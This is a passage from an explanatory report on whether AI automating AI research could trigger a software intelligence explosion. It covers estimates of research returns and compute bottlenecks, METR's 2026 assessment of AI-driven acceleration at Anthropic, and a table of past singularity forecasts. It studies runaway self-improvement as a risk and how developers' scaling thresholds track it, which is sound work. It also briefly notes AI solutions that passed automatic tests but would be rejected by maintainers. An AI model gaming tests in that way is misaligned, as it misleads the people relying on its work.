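| Training image recognition (Epoch AI) | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
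| Training language models (Epoch AI) | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Training for language translation (OpenAI) | Shorter | 4 to 6 months |
| Running language models, by price | From November 2021 | 3.6 months |

The estimate for training language models, from Anson Ho and colleagues, has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson think 8 months is probably too slow, because it leaves out what developers do after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. The price figure is probably too fast, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. They settle on about six months for both training and running efficiency.

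Algorithmic progress outside AI has been much less regular. Researchers compared many families of algorithms on very large problems and found that close to half had barely improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year. Fast improvement is therefore common in computing, but the next kind of algorithm AI uses may not improve as quickly.

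It is also unclear how much of this progress came from researchers' ideas and how much from growing compute. The compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. More compute let researchers run more experiments and work at untried scales, where new algorithms might first become useful. If researchers were making the easy discoveries at each new scale, they would have fewer left to make once compute stopped growing.

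Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this effect from the two studies of image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which partly removes the benefit of moving to larger scales. It found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's 9 months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. This treats the whole difference between the studies as an effect of scale, although they also cover different years. Without some correction, however, Davidson and Houlden would credit researchers with discoveries that depended on ever larger computers.

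Growing compute may also matter for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), citing Gundlach and colleagues (2025), lists a shortage of training compute as a possible separate bottleneck. Even if researchers keep finding better algorithms, a company still needs enough compute to train a more capable model with them.

### From efficiency to an estimate of r

A quick way to estimate r is to divide the doubling time of cumulative research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If cumulative effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 9, r is about 1.3. Epoch AI used a more careful statistical version of this method for computer vision, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

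Epoch AI also looked at four fields less similar to today's leading AI systems. Its estimates were 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming, and 0.8 for computer chess, the only figure below the threshold. None of these studies measured research effort directly, and author counts don't measure how good the researchers were or how much compute each of them had.

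Eth and Davidson thought r might be between 1 and 4 after including improvements in ability and post-training. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because their scenario has no growth in hardware. Progress would slow at the low end of this range and accelerate at the high end. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

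The August sequel shows how much depends on such corrections:

| Step | Estimate of r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the gain in ability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the benefit of designing for larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements that people find before 2030 | 1.2 |

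The corrections roughly triple the first number and then cut the result by 70%, so the final figure is close to the first mostly by chance. Only the first number is a direct statistical estimate. In the second step, for example, Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as training a model with twice as much effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they chose 2. With the other corrections unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final figure of about 1.02, almost exactly the threshold, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

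They also estimated r from efficiency alone, which avoids that guess. The result was about 1 to 2, and they still thought r was fairly likely to be above the threshold.

More recent estimates are slightly higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that finds central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's authors, so it is not an independent check on the Forethought work.

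### Researchers without enough compute

The first of the two main objections is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million extra researchers may be of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2% more compute per employee when σ is 2, but only 0.1% more when σ is 0.1.

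Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into one quantity of effective research effort:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). The table shows F when compute is fixed at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Labour | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
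|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and no amount of labour can raise effort above a ceiling set by compute. The feedback loop then fails, even if r looks high when measured while compute was growing. An explosion would still be possible if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find. But human researchers could then cause an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

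If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, limited compute reduces the contribution of extra labour but does not cap it, so an explosion requires ideas to get harder to find somewhat more slowly than when σ is above 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first model gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

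The second model replaces the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Each such experiment took more compute as those models grew, so its price rose faster than wages even though compute became cheaper. This model gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

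The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Other versions of the calculation did not resolve the conflict. With only DeepMind's data, which had the best wage figures, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

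The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of possible large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Eth and Davidson had already offered several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plenty of AI labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it as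 soon as the answer is clear. It could also concentrate on scaffolding and prompting, which need few large runs.

The first reply is the least convincing if only experiments near the frontier are informative. An algorithm that makes research runs twice as effective usually does the same for the company's largest training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run stays the same. The reply about small tests is better, but predicting from tests a thousandth of the size increases the number of useful experiments only once. To keep increasing that number on the same chips, the artificial researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. Nobody has shown that they would, though a large research workforce could work on improving such predictions.

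In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to. To settle this, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments, and running AI systems as researchers.

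Some other models deliberately leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. In its model, better technology yields more research from each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so making AI copies cheaper to run helps less and less if humans still have to do an essential part of the work. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by assuming full automation from the start.

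### Training takes months

The second main objection is that training takes time. A large model can take three months or more to train, and a better training method can't improve the research workforce until someone has used it to train a new model. If every generation took three months, there could be only four generations in a year, however fast the copies worked.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose the first run takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold. The company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If every run takes 90% as long as the last, all the runs together take at most 20 months, or at most eight if every run takes 75% as long.

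Developers already choose how long to train, and they would have good reason to train for less time if a model became outdated within weeks. They could also improve an existing model through fine-tuning or better scaffolding. Chan and colleagues mention the same workarounds but say it is unclear how far they can go. By Ord's argument about generation times, a minimum of even a few days per generation would prevent literally infinite progress but still allow very rapid progress.

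An efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable. Davidson and Houlden modelled this tradeoff by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If software had to double five times before its pace doubled without this requirement, it has to double six times with it. The change moved their main probabilities by no more than two percentage points. This supports the claim that shortening training runs need not slow progress much, but because the model has no minimum training time, it does not test whether runs can keep getting shorter.

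### The August 2025 simulation

Davidson and Houlden asked both whether an explosion would happen and how large it would be. Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while compute stays fixed. They ran the model many times with random values for four inputs.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
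|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in research speed for each doubling of labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because researchers get in each other's way and have to share the compute. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software supplies half of all progress, that average implies a 10-fold speed-up in software. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

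They estimated the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimated that a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn from birth to adulthood, and assumed that the first fully capable AI researcher would take 10²⁸ to train. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, or between 100 and 1 million times allowing for uncertainty.

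Human learning could be more efficient too. People spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to their jobs, and brains can't copy useful connections from one region to another. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of improvement, with gains from threefold to 100,000-fold. Together, the gains multiply to between four and fourteen powers of ten, but Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to ten because some of the gains might overlap.

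The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year in effective training compute. They acknowledge that the estimate is mostly guesswork. The largest documented gain in their historical data was about a hundredfold, in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years.

During each run, r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero when software hits its limit. With the median inputs, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, or about two of the eleven years' worth of progress. The pace of progress rises by roughly a quarter to a third during that time and then starts to fall. In this typical case, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop.

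The results compare progress after automation with all recent AI progress, from both software and compute. Making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Size of the gain | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress | 18% | 12% |

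Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, because they think at most one digit is meaningful. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took about three years, and going from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took another three. Davidson and Houlden think fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either implausibly large efficiency gains or an entirely new approach to AI.

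The figures for one year depend largely on the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed at its initial speed all year, the chance of at least three years of progress would be the chance that the speed-up is above 6, which is about 60% under the assumed range. The chance of at least ten years would be 17%. The feedback loop matters more for the four-month figures, which at a constant speed would be only about 21% for three years of progress and zero for ten. In some runs, then, progress accelerates sharply, while in others it slows enough to leave the one-year figures almost unchanged.

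Davidson and Houlden also modeled automation arriving gradually over five years. Earlier systems find some of the easy improvements before full automation, which by itself would make the explosion smaller. But this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%. The chance of three years' progress hardly changed, at 59%.

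They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in the past, and it leaves out sudden breakthroughs and the possibility that current methods stop working. It also holds compute constant, which makes the forecast too cautious in one respect, since companies would probably keep buying chips.

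The more serious problem is that the model sets σ to 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If σ is higher, extra researchers can replace compute more easily than the simulation allows. If it is close to zero, 900 times as much labour would barely speed up research, and even the lowest initial speed-up in the simulation would be too high.

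## Anthropic in 2026: measuring the feedback loop inside a company

Eth, Davidson and Houlden's models start after AI systems have taken over all AI research. No company had reached that point by 2026, but a weaker form of the loop, in which AI systems help people build the next ones, could already have been speeding up progress. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR looked for this weaker loop in internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

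METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

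### Eleven weeks of access

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the information it had access to. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient its training methods had become. It also shared figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, as well as staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI systems had done on their own. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld other relevant information in a few cases.

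METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies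 give it access to their models.

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed, though most of the people on the project came to accept the twofold figure. They had some reason to doubt it, since METR had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute meant a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped define the software-only singularity, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

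### What a doubled slope means

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

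A doubled slope means that Anthropic needed half as long to add a given number of points to the index. Because an index like this has no natural unit, the doubling does not mean that the models became twice as intelligent, or that the company's researchers did twice as much work.

Points are easier to picture as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ramez Naam, the technologist who argues that each gain in AI takes more resources than the last, cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of that length. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had fitted a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year to eight of its leading models. The table uses that slope as the baseline and assumes the rule also holds for the AECI.

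| Slope compared with the baseline | AECI points a year | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 7-fold |
| 1.5 | 20 | 17-fold |
| 1.9 | 26 | 36-fold |
| 2.8 | 38 | 200-fold |

These conversions are rough, but they show how much uncertainty METR's confidence interval leaves. The slopes at its two ends differ by less than a factor of two, but after a year that difference would change what the models could do by more than a factor of ten.

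Task length grows only exponentially in every row, and a singularity would require the growth rate itself to keep rising. METR found that the rate had risen once, by an uncertain amount, over a single year. A one-time change to a faster but constant rate would look the same so far.

Progress had sped up in a similar way before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score of any developer began growing 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the rate of improvement without AI systems doing any of the research.

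A steeper slope is also hard to tell from a single jump. If a company's score jumps by 12 points and then rises at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, it will have gained 25.6 points after one year, almost exactly as much as with a slope 1.9 times as steep. The two cases only separate in the second year, when the steeper slope gains about 12 points more. Epoch AI had this problem with industry-wide data in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

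Anthropic's released models fit the jump fairly well. By the company's own calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress, while the later but less capable Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point above it. But METR also had scores for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Thezvi argues that the single jump no longer explains the data once these models are included.

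The unreleased models are also why METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's last published one. Anthropic had given an acceleration of about 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval, so the newest models matter more as evidence that scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview.

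### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, meaning that compute, which had been growing throughout, did not start growing faster when the scores did. This removes the most obvious rival explanation, but the steady growth in compute still contributed to the rise in scores, so this was not a software-only singularity.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Its reasons for the attribution are redacted, so this is the hardest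 of its main findings for anyone else to assess.

METR lists several reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration. Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 20% faster than that, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

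It could also be underestimating. Some growth rates had increased again shortly before the assessment ended, more automation could raise them further, and AECI scores had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Employees gave much larger figures. In interviews and informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

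In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become difficult too. In February, METR (2026) described a study of 57 software developers, who had to specify their tasks in advance. The study may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most, so it could underestimate the gain from AI. METR also repeated its earlier finding that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

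A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from the company, reports what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would get as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is also only a survey, at another company and with different models, but a question about giving up colleagues probably makes people think harder than a Slack poll does.

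### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published several measures of its own before METR arrived. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's programs as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the effect on research. He argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

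In the Cobb-Douglas formula from the previous section, if code has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. A smaller weight gives a smaller gain. The assumption about quality is the weakest part of the argument, because code that takes almost no effort to write may be longer or less useful. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

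In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam, describing the company's chart, notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks but completed none autonomously.

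Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on only a short series, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to hand over. Tasks also count towards the share regardless of their importance, so Claude could lead most of them while people still made the few decisions that determine how good the next model is. This fits McCandlish's summary of METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

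The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Within about six weeks, Anthropic made a stronger claim in the prospectus for its first public share offering, writing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more compute or another input, caused the increase.

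Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The public estimate of 1.9 is not enough to establish this, because it is slightly below 2 and its interval includes values on both sides of 2. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, and METR's baseline may have been a slow one. However, expected progress counts under the policy too, and METR saw much more evidence than it could publish.

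METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reaches a similar view about an earlier date. It agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL adds that METR thought Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration at the time. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

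### Research without an answer key

If models improve mainly at tasks a computer can check, as Salvaggio argues, the AECI will rise faster than their usefulness as researchers. METR had found this kind of gap in ordinary programming. It examined AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions.

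On 20 November, METR published a broader test of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's older set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

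In one of the new tasks, the models designed evaluations of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is more relevant here because designing good evaluations is part of AI research. Similarly, AlphaEvolve and Eurisko both needed people to decide what counted as an improvement.

These results are consistent with METR's earlier report. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks and was less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. Anthropic's staff had also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, who can supply the judgement the models lack. But because people must supply that judgement, the speed-up may stop growing once judgement takes up most of a researcher's remaining time.

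OpenAI's November update gives more detail on how uneven the help is. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. But their estimated success rate rose quickly between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

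### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because she thinks a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they had supplied half of earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast, and if they had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
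2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the same speed requires more labour than it did at the start, so she arrives at a multiplier of perhaps 10.

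She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported. This agreement gives her estimate limited support, because METR considered those reports very weak evidence and her result could easily have been 4 or 20. The square root in the second step, however, is fairly standard. Davidson and Houlden used the same relation for researchers who think faster.

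Her calculation also bears on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, extra labour can at most double research effort, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 from labour alone would be at or beyond the limit. If METR is right about how much AI contributed, Whitfill and Wu's very low estimate of σ becomes harder to believe. It could still be right, because AI may also save compute, for example by catching a faulty experiment before it runs, which would help even if σ were low.

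### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up its own development without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration, as it is in Forethought's model when r is above 1. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced the paper in METR's *Notes* on 22 July 2026, before the work at Anthropic began.

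In a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the current loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very fast progress, and thinks AI will eventually be able to improve itself without people. But he expects diminishing returns to continue even then, unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cotra draws the opposite conclusion in her subtitle, writing that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". That would be earlier than most outside forecasters, including the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, had expected.

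Both accept that AI is already helping researchers a great deal. They differ over how much more the next improvement will help. The table shows why this matters. It assumes a fixed number of chips and people, a first doubling of software efficiency in three months, and that each doubling makes the next one take 41% more work. The columns differ only in how much each doubling speeds up research.

| Improvement in software | Months needed, 7% faster each time | Months needed, 41% faster each time | Months needed, 100% faster each time |
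|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 times | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 16 times | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| 1,024 times | 141 | 30 | 9.9 |
| Infinite | never | never | 10.2 |

At 41%, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and the loop just sustains itself. Five gains of 7% multiply to 41%, so the loop in the first column is five times too weak, a shortfall at the more favourable end of Naam's range. The last column behaves like Cotra's compounding case. The percentages are invented for illustration, and in reality growing compute and hiring would keep progress in the first column from slowing so much.

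METR's main result applies to the first row, where the columns are identical. It measures how fast Anthropic was moving, whereas the dispute is about how that speed will change as the models improve. Cotra's third step is relevant to that dispute, because if ideas keep getting harder to find and other inputs grow no faster than before, AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold the doubled pace. A steady slope would therefore show that the feedback was still getting stronger, though not by enough for a runaway.

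Naam's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI. In data the company released in September, its models succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July's figure was no better than the average for the first seven months. METR had estimated about three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's own benchmark tasks. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

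These data are good evidence that AI was not close to doing research by itself in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the current feedback loop, because an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make a researcher much faster. The flat trend is also out of date, since OpenAI's later figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling between March and October.

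Naam replies in a follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which already mentions METR's November update, that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete at 80% success still grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied. Both claims can be true, because a model can go from 23% to 46% on longer tasks without coming near 80%. That threshold matters most if AI is to work for weeks without supervision and least if someone is there to catch its mistakes.

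Naam calculated his factor of 5 to 10 before METR's report appeared, so it does not account for the finding at Anthropic. His follow-up uses hardly any data from Anthropic because, he says, the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Cotra wrote the day after the report and relied on METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. If the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, the loop in the autumn of 2026 was probably stronger than an estimate based on OpenAI's results up to July suggests, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to tell whether it was five times stronger.

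METR looked for signs of diminishing returns and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It also warned of a significant risk that progress could accelerate again. It was not confident in these conclusions because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This analysis would help most in deciding between Naam's and Cotra's views, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted it.

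## Why predicted dates missed, and how the current ones are doing

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year joined a list of dated forecasts that goes back to the 1950s. The oldest in the table below is Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that by 2000 a computer would pass the Turing test 30% of the time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses it as its opening example. The most detailed is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The last column shows how each forecast stood at the end of November 2026.

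| Who | Made in | Date | What was to happen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | 2000 | A computer passes the Turing test 30% of the time | Missed |
| Ulam, recalling von Neumann | 1958 | None | A singularity in human history | Cannot be scored |
| Von Foerster and co-authors | 1960 | 13 November 2026 | World population becomes infinite | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | An ultraintelligent machine | Missed |
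| Good | 1965 | 2000 | The same, "more probable than not" | Missed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | About 2036 | Artificial researchers multiply without limit | Open |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | A $10 million computer as powerful as a brain | Came true in 2004, if his estimate for the brain is right |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | Superhuman intelligence | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | The same | Open |
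| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 to 2025 | Runaway growth in computing speed | Missed |
| Singularity Institute | About 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | Its own AI surpasses humans | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | The singularity | Open |
| Roodman | 2020 | 2047, give or take 16 years | World output becomes infinite in his model | Open |
| Eth and Davidson | 2025 | None | A software explosion once AI does all AI research | Cannot be scored yet |
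| AI 2027 | 2025 | 2027 to early 2028 | An intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | Open |
| Altman | 2026 | Already | The singularity | Cannot be scored |

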